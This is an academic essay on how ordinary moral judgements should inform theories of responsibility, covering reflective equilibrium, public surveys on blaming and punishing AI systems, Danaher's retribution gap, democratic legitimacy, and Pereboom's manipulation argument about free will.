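If a theory must answer to ordinary practice, that practice has to be in reasonable order. Argetsinger and Vargas (2022), in *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?*, doubt that it is. They imagine Tara, who reads a headline about a repeat felon charged with a deadly shooting and hopes that he will never leave prison. She then learns that a notoriously racist district attorney brought the case that led to his past convictions. She remembers an unsavoury rumour about the attorney, thinks of her own support for police reform, and starts to reconsider.

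According to most philosophical theories, a person is responsible if he can recognise and respond to reasons, or if his action expresses what he values. Tara considers neither. The attorney's record bears on whether the man is guilty, but her commitment to police reform has nothing to do with this shooting. Argetsinger and Vargas think many everyday judgements are like Tara's. They cite research showing that first impressions of a person are hard to shift, and evidence on how dislike, bad outcomes and the wording of a story affect judgements.

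Any theory can dismiss an occasional verdict as a mistake, but this becomes harder as the mistakes multiply. Argetsinger and Vargas know of no systematic estimate of how many judgements are distorted in this way, and ask whether it might be 15% or 85%. Their argument requires only that the share is not trivial.

They conclude that theorists face a dilemma. A theory of responsibility should describe what people are talking about when they blame each other, and it should also guide them. If it follows practice closely, it inherits the biases in that practice and can't guide people to judge differently. If it departs from practice, it needs a justification that doesn't come from the practice alone.

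One way to avoid justifying a theory's authority over ordinary practice is to treat everyday judgement as an imperfect instrument for detecting what the theory describes. Argetsinger and Vargas call this the Authoritative Armchair. They reply that everyday judgement may be too poor an instrument to detect anything as subtle as responsiveness to reasons, and that we still need to know why the theory has authority over the practice.

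A philosopher could also disregard ordinary practice and conclude that when people don't judge as her theory says, those people are wrong, but she would then have to show that her theory is still about responsibility. Argetsinger and Vargas cite Daniel Dennett's comparison with "chmess", an invented variant of chess. A philosopher might discover many truths about chmess without telling chess players anything they wanted to know.

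The opposite strategy, called Ascriptivism, fits the theory to our existing practices, including the messy ways people reach verdicts. Even a perfect description of how people blame each other wouldn't explain why they should keep doing it this way, so the Ascriptivist also needs a separate justification.

The dilemma is perhaps less sharp than it looks, because people also criticise each other's verdicts. If Tara's wife told her, "You only think that because you dislike the attorney", Tara would probably take this as an objection. Most people already agree that a verdict shouldn't depend on someone's skin colour or on the judge's mood, so a theorist can often correct one part of the practice by appealing to another. The theorist still has to explain why the criticism should prevail over the verdict, but she isn't relying entirely on standards from outside the practice.

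Vargas's own solution is revisionism, which he defends in *Building Better Beings* (2013). A revisionist accepts that the best theory of responsibility conflicts with some of people's current beliefs about it, and proposes that they change those beliefs instead of giving up on responsibility. Vargas justifies holding people responsible on the grounds that it helps them become better at recognising moral considerations and acting on them. He can therefore argue for correcting the practice without relying on how people currently judge. Blaming a nurse more because she is unpopular doesn't teach anyone to take better care of patients, so a revisionist can reject that part of the practice even if it is common.

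A sceptic can repeat that blame may be useful even when nobody deserves it. Revisionists can reply that usefulness justifies the rules, and the rules then decide individual cases. Football has an offside rule because it makes for a better game, but a player is offside because of where he was standing. Similarly, a nurse may be blameworthy because she ignored a collapsing patient, even though the norm she broke exists for its effects. Sceptics will probably say that this isn't the desert they were denying, in which case revisionism has changed the subject. How serious that is depends on whether people who blame the nurse are more concerned with basic desert or with the care she owed the patient.

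### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have a standard procedure, now called reflective equilibrium, for using judgements and theories to correct each other. The political philosopher John Rawls outlined a version of it in 1951. Philosophers start with judgements about cases and set aside any that people made in ignorance or haste, or that have a debunking explanation. They then look for principles that fit the remaining judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise one or the other, and they continue until the principles and judgements cohere. In "wide" reflective equilibrium, both must also fit relevant background theories, such as psychological theories of human attention.

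If we judge that the triage nurse is blameless because she had no warning that the rating was wrong, we might adopt the principle that people are blameworthy for relying on a tool only if they had reason to doubt it. But a manager who bought the tool without asking how often it fails seems blameworthy too, and he had no reason to doubt it because he never looked for one. We could revise the principle to say that people are blameworthy only if they had reason to doubt the tool or neglected a duty to look for such a reason.

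The revised principle fits both cases, but it also implies that a third person may share the blame. She is a senior nurse whose job includes auditing the tool's ratings, and she skipped the last audit. Few respondents would think of blaming her, since she was at home when the man died. If they accept on reflection that she may be partly to blame, the principle has corrected their first judgement. If they still think she is blameless after reflecting, we may have to revise the principle again.

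This procedure avoids both extremes in Argetsinger and Vargas's dilemma because it gives judgements weight but leaves all of them open to correction. It does not completely escape the dilemma, though. Someone with a consistent prejudice can bring his principles and judgements into perfect agreement, so much depends on whether he recognises and removes the prejudice at the start. The procedure also doesn't specify when to revise a principle and when to give up a judgement. Savulescu (2025), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics*, says it is "not exactly clear" how to decide this and describes it as work to be done.

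### Using the public's judgements

The judgements usually come from the philosopher applying the procedure. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, propose taking them from the public. Their main example is the Moral Machine study, in which Awad and colleagues collected over 40 million responses to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. Participants preferred to save more lives over fewer, the young over the old, women over men, and people of high social status over people of low status.

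Savulescu and colleagues reject simply programming cars to follow these preferences, because a majority can be prejudiced. They also reject ignoring the preferences, since moral theories themselves rely on somebody's intuitions, and relying only on philosophers would replace the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". In their procedure, researchers first check that answers survive changes in wording and order, that participants understood the question and had time to think, and that the sample represents the population. Deliberators then compare the remaining preferences with several moral theories. A preference gains support when theories that disagree about fundamentals all endorse it, and deliberators should discard one that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is. The procedure aims to produce a policy that is both legitimate and morally defensible,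 rather than to establish which theory is correct, as Rawls's does.

Saving the greater number does well on this test. In one survey that Savulescu describes, 107 of 109 people chose to save five lives rather than one, and the other 2 chose to toss a coin. Utilitarianism supports saving the five because it does more good. Rawls's contractualism, which is based on what people would choose if they didn't know which of the six they would be, supports it too. The preference for saving women fails the test because none of the theories under consideration supports it.

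Whether to consider age is a harder question. Utilitarians would usually save the young, who have more life ahead of them, and contractualists plausibly would too. But a German government ethics commission prohibits any distinction by age, a position Savulescu and colleagues associate with Kant. They admit that they have no "ready recipe" for such conflicts.

The lack of weights is a serious gap because the procedure can justify different policies from the same data. If the deliberators count theories equally, most favor the young, two to one, but adding two theories that demand equal treatment would reverse the result. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that when theories conflict, deliberators could give more weight to those that better reflect public views. Public opinion would then count twice, once as the preference under examination and again in the weighting of the theories used to examine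 it.

The procedure may also launder prejudice. Savulescu and colleagues call intuitions "laundered" when researchers have removed as much bias from them as they can. But screening for wording and order effects catches only unstable answers, and many prejudices are very stable. In a study that Savulescu and colleagues mention, people always chose to save a non-disabled person over a disabled one, even when the disability was described as mild. This preference might survive the screening. A utilitarian might also endorse it, believing that disability greatly reduces well-being. Many people, including doctors, assume that it does, but disabled people often report high satisfaction with their lives. If the deliberators share the public's mistaken assumption, the procedure will make the preference look better justified than it did before.

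Savulescu and colleagues also want researchers to correct what people say by looking at what they do. In surveys, fewer than 45% of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, but over 90% of those who received the diagnosis did so. But women who choose to have the test may differ from those who decline it. Behaviour is also not always a better guide to someone's considered judgement. If a manager says that nurses shouldn't take the blame for software errors, and then blames one when a journalist calls, the manager's original view may be the right one.

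*Justification of principles for healthcare priority setting* largely agrees with this approach but objects that Savulescu and colleagues seem to treat public values and moral theory as two separate sources of justification. It argues that justification comes from reflective equilibrium as a whole, and that a considered judgement from the public deserves the same weight as one from a philosopher. This seems right for the question of who is responsible. Popularity may help make a policy legitimate, but it gives a judgement about the nurse extra authority only to the extent that agreement is evidence for that judgement.

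### Who can overrule whom

Lima and Cha (2021), in *Descriptive AI Ethics*, propose a similar exchange between surveys and philosophy, with responsibility gaps as their main example. Philosophers would raise questions and hypotheses, researchers would test them on the public, and philosophers would use the results to refine their arguments, in a repeating cycle. They recommend interviews and other qualitative methods as well as surveys. An earlier study they cite illustrates why public opinion can't settle matters alone. People wanted to punish automated systems while recognising that punishing them was neither possible nor likely to succeed.

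Lima and Cha don't say what should happen when the two disciplines disagree. The answer depends on the stage of the inquiry.

Someone first has to specify which notion of responsibility is at issue. If the question is whether a nurse deserves blame, philosophers can rule out a survey that asked who should pay compensation, however large it was. But they can't decide by themselves what ordinary people mean by "responsible". If interviews show that most respondents take it to mean "in charge", a philosopher who reads their answers as judgments about blame has misread them.

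When survey researchers measure what people think, philosophers have to accept the results. Sparrow, for example, expected people to baulk at the idea of a responsible robot, and he has to accept that Kneer and Christen's participants did not. A philosopher can still object that a survey measured the wrong thing, but he must then say what a better question would be and accept the answer to it.

Debunking a judgement by diagnosing its causes requires both experiment and philosophy. Suppose researchers find that people blame a triage tool's manufacturer more when it is foreign. Only an experiment can establish this, and a philosopher who feels sure that nationality doesn't affect whom people blame is wrong. But the experiment doesn't show that nationality *ought* to make no difference, which is a moral premise the debunking argument needs. That premise is easy to accept in this case, but it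 is much less obvious whether an AI's human-like voice or the manufacturer's wealth is irrelevant to who should answer for a death.

Philosophers then test the surviving judgements against principles. A survey can't show that an argument is invalid, but it can undermine a premise, such as the claim that everyone finds some conclusion absurd. If a judgement has survived every attempt to debunk it, a philosopher whose principle conflicts with it has to give a reason for rejecting it other than the principle itself.

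Applying the result to a real hospital involves people from outside philosophy and survey research. An engineer can tell both the philosopher and the survey researcher that the nurse never saw the information they assumed she had. In that case, a principle about what overseers should notice may be correct but not apply to her.

### Two findings from one survey

Two findings from Kneer and Christen's war-crime survey show how this could work, because they fare very differently. Participants held the AI pilot at least partly responsible for bombing the surrendering soldiers, and they held the general more responsible when he sent an AI than when he sent a human. This example assumes that "responsible" means blameworthy in both findings.

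The finding about the AI conflicts with a well-supported principle that only those who can understand moral demands and respond to them are appropriate targets of blame. This principle is weaker than Sparrow's requirement that a responsible machine be able to suffer, which many philosophers reject. It is also grounded in ordinary practice, because it explains why people exempt small children from blame and don't resent hurricanes. Anyone who gave it up to blame the AI would need another explanation of those exemptions.

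The finding is also not very robust. The result was weaker in Japan, and participants in Joo's experiments, who could also blame a programmer and a company, assigned the AI little responsibility. Some of Kneer and Christen's participants may also have assumed that an AI capable of making its own decisions understood what it was doing. If so, they were applying the principle rather than rejecting it.

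It therefore seems reasonable to revise the judgement and claim only that a machine could be blameworthy if it really understood that it was killing people who had surrendered and could have decided not to. This claim agrees with the principle, but it gives us no reason to blame a triage tool that lacks such understanding.

The finding about the general was significant in all three countries, and it fits what we believe about supervision. A surgeon who hands part of an operation to a student has to watch more closely than one who hands it to an experienced colleague, because she can rely less on the student to notice a mistake. Likewise, a general can expect an experienced human pilot to recognise a surrender and refuse to attack. If he has less reason to expect this of an AI, he has a stronger duty to test it, limit its targets and keep a way to stop it. Himmelreich reaches a compatible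 conclusion by a different argument, that a commander who can't control what an autonomous weapon does still controls the risk that it will cause harm.

The survey and the duty of supervision support each other in suggesting that a general who deploys an AI has more to answer for, and deserves more blame if he neglects the extra precautions. They don't show that he deserves the blame a human pilot would have deserved for the bombing itself. Sparrow could accept that the general has stronger duties and still hold that nobody is to blame for the choice of target.

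The finding would also lose its support if people blame the general only because they want a human to blame. Researchers could test this by comparing a version in which he tests the AI thoroughly and restricts its targets with one in which he does neither. If participants are responding to a failure of supervision, careful preparation should remove most of the extra blame. If they blame him just as much either way, they probably just want a human to blame.

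Equally strong evidence can leave one claim improbable and another probable. To use invented numbers, suppose each finding is twice as likely if the corresponding claim is true as if it is false. Someone who began with a probability of .05 that the AI is blameworthy should raise it to about .10. If she began with .70 for the claim about the general, she should raise that to about .82. The evidence doubled the odds in each case, but she should still reject the first claim and can be fairly confident of the second.

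A critic could fairly complain that philosophers who proceed in this way will keep the findings they like and revise the rest, and so never learn anything from the public. To guard against this, they should say in advance which results would make them change a principle. In the case of the AI pilot, suppose people learn that the machine has no understanding of what surrender means, can also blame any of the humans involved, and have time to hear the arguments on both sides. If most of them still blamed the machine, and nobody could find a debunking explanation, the principle that blame requires moral understanding would need revision or a better defence.

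## Surveys as evidence about consequences and legitimacy

A philosopher who concludes that people are wrong to blame an AI pilot for a bombing can set their judgement aside more easily than a defence ministry, which has to deal with those people afterwards. Central bankers face a similar problem when a false rumour spreads that a bank is failing. The rumour is no evidence about the bank's finances, but if enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, the bank may fail.

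Surveys about AI could therefore matter to policy even if they provide no evidence about who is to blame. People's reactions are easier to predict when nearly everyone shares a bias, even though that bias makes their agreement worthless as evidence of the triage nurse's guilt. The prediction can still fail if people don't act as they tell researchers they would.

### Danaher's retribution gap

The best-known prediction of this kind comes from Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Lawyers already worried that people injured by robots would have nobody to claim compensation from, since negligence law often requires that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the injury. Danaher thinks lawmakers can solve that problem fairly easily, by making manufacturers pay regardless of fault or by setting up an insurance fund. He argues that the desire to see a wrongdoer punished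 is much harder to satisfy:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to blame and punish that agent, or someone they think is responsible for it.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more of these outcomes.
3. So people will look to blame and punish robots, or the manufacturers and programmers behind them.
4. But neither the robots nor the people behind them will be appropriate targets.
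5. If people want to punish someone and there is no appropriate target, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create retribution gaps.

For the first step, Danaher cites evidence that people tend to see agency even where there is none, that every human society punishes, and that people in experiments will punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. He also cites research by Carlsmith and Darley suggesting that people punish according to what they think the wrongdoer deserves. Some of their participants said they favoured deterrence but in practice punished according to desert, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys on punishment.

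The fourth step resembles the argument for a responsibility gap, but Danaher sets a higher standard for blame. He thinks retributive punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence. A programmer who was merely careless might owe the dead man's family compensation without deserving criminal punishment. Large teams also build these systems, so even if the people involved deserve some blame, each may deserve only a little, far less than would match the gravity of a death. Danaher claims only that punishing a manufacturer becomes harder to justify as machines act more independently, not that it is never right.

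A believer in retribution could object that there is no gap, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this as a point about justice. The gap he describes is between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves, and he thinks it matters because of how people may try to close it.

They may punish the wrong party. Kneer and Christen point out that this mistake can go in two directions. People may condemn a programmer who took every precaution, or they may blame the machine and so excuse a manager who took none. Companies could also encourage the second mistake deliberately. Danaher cites a study in which people held robots less responsible the less human they looked, and he warns that a manufacturer could make its products more humanlike to draw blame away from itself. (Joo's experiments left it unclear whether a company would really benefit.)

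Danaher also fears that people could lose trust in the law. He relies on work by Paul Robinson and colleagues, who argue that most people share fairly fixed intuitions about punishment. When a legal system departs from those intuitions, they argue, people lose trust in it and may even turn to vigilantism. Robinson's critics reply that these intuitions vary between cultures and can change. If the critics are right, people may get used to harm that nobody deserves punishment for. Danaher adds that the public might then be more willing to listen to opponents of retribution.

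One proposal for closing the gap is to apply the military idea of command responsibility to companies, so that senior managers know in advance that they will answer for whatever their robots do. Danaher recalls Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes. A rule that strict would punish managers who don't deserve it, but a more lenient rule might leave nobody to punish.

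### Testing whether people want to punish machines

Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, tested part of this argument on 3,315 US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each participant read about an AI program, a robot or a human that caused harm in medicine or war, either under supervision or autonomously. They then rated how much to punish that agent, on a four-point scale from 0 to 3. The average rating was 1.42 for AI programs and robots, and 2.41 for humans. Participants also wanted to punish others connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer and its supervisor.

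The participants who judged machines also said what they thought punishing one would achieve. On a five-point scale centred on zero, they doubted that it would satisfy the demand for retribution (−0.89) or deter the machine from future offences (−0.75). They were more inclined to think a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55). They opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation. A smaller replication with a demographically representative sample of 244 people gave similar results.

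Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction, since people want to punish machines but don't expect it to work. The averages probably exaggerate it, because the people who wanted more punishment were also more likely to think it would deter (*r* = 0.34) or satisfy retribution (*r* = 0.28). To some extent, then, the people who wanted punishment were not the ones who doubted its value. But these correlations are modest, so many participants must have held both views. The researchers suggest that people may really want to reform the machine, but those who believed in reform were no keener on punishment than anyone else (*r* = −0.02).

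Participants also disagreed widely. The standard deviation of the punishment ratings for machines was 1.28. If participants had split evenly among the four possible answers, it would have been about 1.12, so the answers were bunched towards the two ends of the scale. The public may therefore include one group that strongly wants to punish machines and another that finds it pointless, but a legislature that read only the average would expect the public as a whole to want this only mildly.

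These results support Danaher's claim that people will look for someone to punish, whether the machine or its makers. They don't show that people will stay dissatisfied, since punishing the manufacturer might be enough for them. Danaher doubts it, because after the 2008 financial crisis many people weren't content with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers punished. But Lima and colleagues leave this question for future research, and their survey didn't measure trust in the law.

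People may also be less inclined to punish a robot when they meet it face to face. Lee, Ruijten and Frank (2021) found that people who watched a robot on video online showed some willingness to punish it, but participants in the laboratory neither blamed nor punished it.

### Punishment with real money

A questionnaire rating doesn't cost anyone money, but *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) used real payments to test whether people can evade punishment by delegating to a machine. Its 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten picture puzzles and then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would count. For some the agent was another participant, and for others an algorithm that made errors at the same rate as the people in the room. The researchers picked one answer at random, and if it was right, a third person received extra money. That person decided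 in advance, for each situation, whether to raise or cut the chooser's pay, by up to 40 units (€4).

After a wrong answer, the average changes to the chooser's pay were:

| Agent available | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Human | +7.29 | +8.26 |
| Machine | +8.53 | +12.96 |

People who delegated to the machine did significantly better than people who could have delegated to it but used their own answers (*p* = 0.041). Delegating to a human made no significant difference (*p* = 0.559). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

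This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Finding an effect in one group and not in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. A direct comparison of the two kinds of delegator, using the published averages and standard deviations, gives a *p*-value of about 0.2. The average chooser also received a reward even after a wrong answer, so delegating to a machine increased people's bonus by about 44 cents rather than sparing them a penalty. The result therefore conflicts less than it first seems to with the finding that people hold a general more responsible for sending an AI pilot.

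Participants didn't exploit the effect, either. About 56% delegated when the agent was a machine and 46% when it was human, but the difference was not significant, and those who expected to have made more errors were more likely to delegate. Feier and colleagues warn that companies might behave differently once they learn that machines can deflect punishment. The concern is reasonable, but a failed puzzle that costs a stranger some money is very different from a death in a waiting room.

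In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), Leib, Koebis and Soraperra report an experiment in which participants could spend their own money to punish people who had behaved selfishly after advice from an AI, advice from a human or no advice. Differences in how participants viewed these people did not lead to matching differences in punishment. Participants may have been unwilling to spend more, or the differences in their views may have been too small to affect what they did. In either case, a hospital that wants to predict whether a family will sue shouldn't rely on ratings of blame alone.

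Feier and colleagues mention a possible real-world example of misplaced retribution. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people there attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had nothing to do with her death. But the attackers may also have been frightened of the cars or angry that companies were testing them on local streets.

### Legitimacy and compliance

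Public reactions also affect whether rules work. If people see a rule as arbitrary, they are less likely to obey it, report breaches of it or cooperate with those who enforce it. The psychologist Tom Tyler developed the best-known version of this argument in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), arguing that people comply largely because they see the authorities as legitimate, not only because they fear punishment.

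Suppose a new law says that nobody is liable when an approved triage tool makes a mistake. Even if the law is just, patients may refuse to let the tool assess them, and jurors may look for a reason to find the hospital liable anyway. Lawmakers would then have good reason to care what the public thinks, even if they were sure the public was mistaken.

But Tyler emphasised fair procedures, and people can accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. This matters for Danaher's prediction because a hospital might keep the family's trust without punishing anyone if it holds an open inquiry, lets them ask questions and explains why the nurse was not at fault. Vignette experiments about harm caused by AI usually ask whom people hold responsible or want to punish, which may be the wrong question for predicting compliance. Researchers could instead describe several ways of investigating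 the same death and ask which people would accept, including when the inquiry clears everyone.

### Acceptance and justification

One objection to the argument from consequences is that people can accept an unjust rule. It would be wrong to sack the nurse for something that wasn't her fault, even if sacking her would calm the town. Supporters of the argument can agree with this and keep their position. A prediction that the town will be angry gives the hospital a reason to prepare an explanation, but it doesn't make every way of reducing the anger permissible. Critics should also accept that a just rule may fail to protect anyone if people won't follow it. When two rules are equally just, it is sensible to choose the one that people will accept.

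Critics can also point out that the people who gain from an opinion may have created it. Suppose a manufacturer spends years advertising its triage tool as an independent "colleague", and patients come to blame the tool for its mistakes. A survey would accurately predict their reaction, but it would be perverse for the manufacturer to cite the survey as a reason to blame the tool instead of the company. Every opinion has causes, so outside influence alone doesn't discredit one. A better test is whether people would still hold the opinion if they knew who had encouraged it and why.

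Finally, the law may be right to lead public opinion. When the US Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, most Americans still disapproved of it, and the Court was right not to wait for them to change their minds. Someone who accepts the argument in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* that retributive intuitions can't justify punishment here may want lawmakers to resist those intuitions too. Lima and colleagues suggest that people might lose interest in punishing machines if told that it would achieve nothing, though their correlations can't show that this would work. Even lawmakers who intend to lead opinion need to know how far ahead of it they are. A survey taken under today's laws may not predict how people will react once they are used to different ones, and lawmakers who prefer to follow opinion should acknowledge this.

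### What democracy adds

Public opinion matters because of its effects. In a democracy it also matters because people who have to live under a rule are entitled to a share in making it, whether or not they are right. An engineer's vote counts no more than anyone else's, even on a question about engineering, and a vote of 51 to 49 can settle which law to adopt although it is weak evidence that the law is good.

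This authority covers only some questions about AI. Voters can decide how much risk of error to accept in exchange for shorter waiting times, and they can require manufacturers to compensate victims regardless of fault. These are choices among policies that may all be permissible, and whose benefits and burdens will fall on the voters themselves. But a vote can't make the nurse blameworthy, and voters have no authority to punish her if she isn't.

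The largest recent study of such policy preferences is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People in all seven countries supported regulation, and on average they preferred safety, government authority and international rules. The preference for safety was about four times as strong as the other two, though in China it wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.072).

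Aiming at safety raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, from about 44% to about 56%. But in about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so respondents couldn't choose between aims. When the aims differed, the safety proposal must therefore have won about 60% of the time, which is a clear majority, but respondents still chose innovation in about 40% of these pairs. The countries also differed on other points, with Brazilians slightly preferring self-regulation by firms and Chinese respondents preferring national rules.

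Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation in line with such preferences is more likely to keep public trust and last politically, and that the American emphasis on innovation and self-regulation conflicts with what Americans want. They measured these preferences but did not test whether people would comply more with rules they prefer. They also did not ask about blame or liability, so their experiment is not evidence for punishing a manufacturer. Preferences may also shift, since respondents who saw AI as riskier cared more about safety, and a serious accident could lead more people to see it that way.

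### Why a poll isn't deliberation

Survey respondents have not exercised democratic authority. Nobody elected them to speak for others, and they usually don't know what will happen to their answers. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) places surveys on the ladder of citizen participation that Sherry Arnstein proposed in 1969. Opinion surveys are on the fourth of its eight rungs, "consultation", where people can state their views but have no power over what anyone does with them.

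Tahaei and colleagues reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys about AI, leaving out polling organisations such as Pew and Gallup. Fourteen papers claimed a representative sample, but they used that word inconsistently. Thirty-eight did not report testing their questions before the survey began. Five acknowledged funding from private companies and 15 did not disclose their funding. These omissions don't prove that the surveys were bad, because researchers sometimes test their questions without mentioning it, but a government that wants to use one of these surveys often can't tell how much to trust it.

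The reviewers also had problems when they piloted a survey in six countries in 2023. They offered it only in English, and some people replied in other languages. They discarded 12 of the 300 responses because these seemed AI-generated or copied from the internet. Such answers don't record anyone's opinion, and they have probably become harder to detect since.

Lundgren and Tallberg avoided several of these problems. They registered their questions in advance, had them professionally translated, and set quotas for age, gender and education. But respondents could only choose between the options they were given, so someone who wanted to ban AI from policing, or who cared mainly about who pays for its mistakes, had no way to say so.

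Informed deliberation lets people change the question they are considering. Suppose a health authority brings together 50 residents to discuss triage tools. They hear from nurses, engineers and bereaved families, and ask how often the tool is wrong and how often nurses were wrong before it was introduced. Some may start by asking whom to punish after a death and end by asking why nobody has to tell the family what went wrong. The residents can then give the authority their reasons as well as a vote count. The authority can check whether the reasons are sound, and must answer them if it decides otherwise.

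Deliberation has its own weaknesses. Whoever chooses the speakers can influence the result, confident people may dominate the discussion, and 50 residents have no more right to decide for everyone else than 1,000 survey respondents do. The residents' conclusions may also predict public reactions less well than a poll, because most of the public will not have heard the evidence. A health authority that wants to know how people will react to the next death should run a poll. For advice on what the rules should be, it should ask people who have had time to study the question, and leave the decision to a body that voters can remove.

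## The manipulation argument and what surveys show about it

A well-known argument about free will makes a good test of these views on lay intuitions. It starts from a reaction to a story, and researchers have put very similar stories to ordinary people. The stories are about human beings whom somebody secretly controls, and incompatibilists use them to argue that nobody in a deterministic world is responsible for anything. De Marco and Cyr, in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, set out the argument roughly as follows:

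1. A manipulated agent is not responsible for what the manipulator made her do.
2. No difference that matters to responsibility separates her from an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. So ordinary agents in deterministic worlds are not responsible for what they do.

Both premises must be true of the same kind of manipulation, and it is hard to find a kind that satisfies both. Björnsson points out in *Outsourcing the deep self* that very intrusive manipulation makes it easy to excuse the victim but hard to believe that she resembles an ordinary person. With gentler manipulation, the resemblance is easier to believe but the victim is harder to excuse.

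### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom tries to avoid this problem by moving from one kind of case to the other in small steps. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for selfish reasons and meets the conditions compatibilists usually set for responsibility. His desire to kill is not irresistible, he approves of the desire he acts on, and he would have decided differently if his reasons had been different enough.

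- **Case 1:** Neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain from a distance. Just before he thinks about what to do, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. Without the button he would not have done it.
- **Case 2:** The neuroscientists program Plum in advance to behave as they intend.
- **Case 3:** Plum grows up in an egoistic society that gives him the same tendencies.
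- **Case 4:** Plum acquires these tendencies in an ordinary deterministic world, and nobody manipulates him.

Many readers think that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. Pereboom argues that nothing relevant changes from one case to the next. It does not seem to matter whether the scientists acted this morning or years ago, or whether Plum's egoism came from scientists or from his neighbours. If so, Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and neither is anyone else in a world like that. To resist this conclusion, a compatibilist must either hold Plum responsible in Case 1 or find a step where something relevant changes.

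### Holding the victim responsible

Philosophers call the first option the hard-line reply. Harry Frankfurt held an extreme version, on which the origin of the conditions that lead someone to act doesn't affect how freely he acts. If Plum's mind is in the right state when he decides, it makes no difference how it got there.

Because it is hard to believe that Plum is responsible, other hard-liners try to explain why he *seems* not to be. John Martin Fischer suggests that readers are noticing Plum's loss of autonomy, which Fischer thinks responsibility does not require. Others suspect that readers focus on blaming the neuroscientists and overlook Plum's share of the blame. De Marco and Cyr describe a case that tests this suspicion. Natalie is a very kind woman until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values while she sleeps. When she wakes up, she decides to kill her neighbour and does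 so. Nobody manipulated Natalie, so readers who excuse her can't be shifting the blame to a manipulator.

Michael McKenna reverses Pereboom's argument. He starts with Case 4, where he thinks an open-minded person should be undecided about Plum's responsibility. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, she should be undecided about Case 1 as well. McKenna also points to people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling it, as some new parents and religious converts report. They are perhaps the closest real examples of manipulated agents. Both arguments are valid. If two cases are alike, we should carry over whichever judgement we have better reason to hold, so someone who is confident that Plum isn't responsible when the button is pressed, but unsure whether determinism rules out responsibility, should still reason from Case 1 to Case 4.

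Some replies are milder. Montminy and Tinney argue that the Plum of Case 1 is less blameworthy than an ordinary murderer because it is harder for him to do the right thing. McKenna has suggested that victims of manipulation like Plum are fully responsible for what they do but can't be responsible for the characters they act from, so they are responsible for fewer things.

Readers may excuse the victim for some reason other than determinism. De Marco and Cyr adapt one of Alfred Mele's stories, about a kind woman called Paru whom manipulators turn into a killer. Until the last moment, it is open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. Nothing determines her choice, yet she still seems not to be responsible for it. Incompatibilists who believe that people can be responsible in an indeterministic world therefore also have to explain why manipulation undermines responsibility.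 Sceptics who think that nobody is ever responsible can accept that Paru isn't either.

### Looking for a relevant difference

The second option, the soft-line reply, is to excuse the victim but deny that ordinary people in a deterministic world are like her. Its supporters have proposed two main differences.

In another of Mele's stories, Sally is among the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists replaces her values overnight with those of a murderer called Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck is responsible for what he has become because he deliberately trained himself to be wholehearted about cruelty. Sally now has the same values, but the psychologists bypassed her capacity to examine her values and keep or reject them.

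This differs from the bypassing Murray and Nahmias had in mind, because Sally's new desire does lead her to kill George, although she didn't acquire that desire through her own reasoning. Determinism doesn't imply this kind of bypassing either, since earlier events could make it inevitable that a person will change her values by thinking over a good argument.

Bypassing alone can't be enough to excuse someone, however, as De Marco (2023), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, explains. Many everyday influences may change what people want without engaging their judgement. Mele imagines Carl, who has given up snacks but sometimes gives in to a resistible urge. If a manipulator produced some of these urges with subliminal messages, Carl would still be responsible for eating the snacks. Mele therefore excuses an agent like Sally on the basis of several conditions together:

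- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing, and she was responsible for having those values.
- Very recently, bypassing that she did not consent to and isn't responsible for transformed her values suddenly and radically, so that the act attracted her.
- As a result, either she can't bring herself to do otherwise, or she can only because of other values that the bypassing gave her.

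These conditions excuse Natalie as well as Sally, because a storm can bypass someone's judgement as thoroughly as a psychologist can. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) uses the case of Ernie against bypassing views. A goddess called Diana knows the laws of a deterministic world and its entire present state. She creates the zygote that will become Ernie, knowing that in 30 years he will do exactly what she wants. Ernie develops normally, so nothing bypasses his judgement and the conditions don't excuse him. Yet many readers think he is not responsible, or is less responsible than an identical man whose zygote came about in the usual way.

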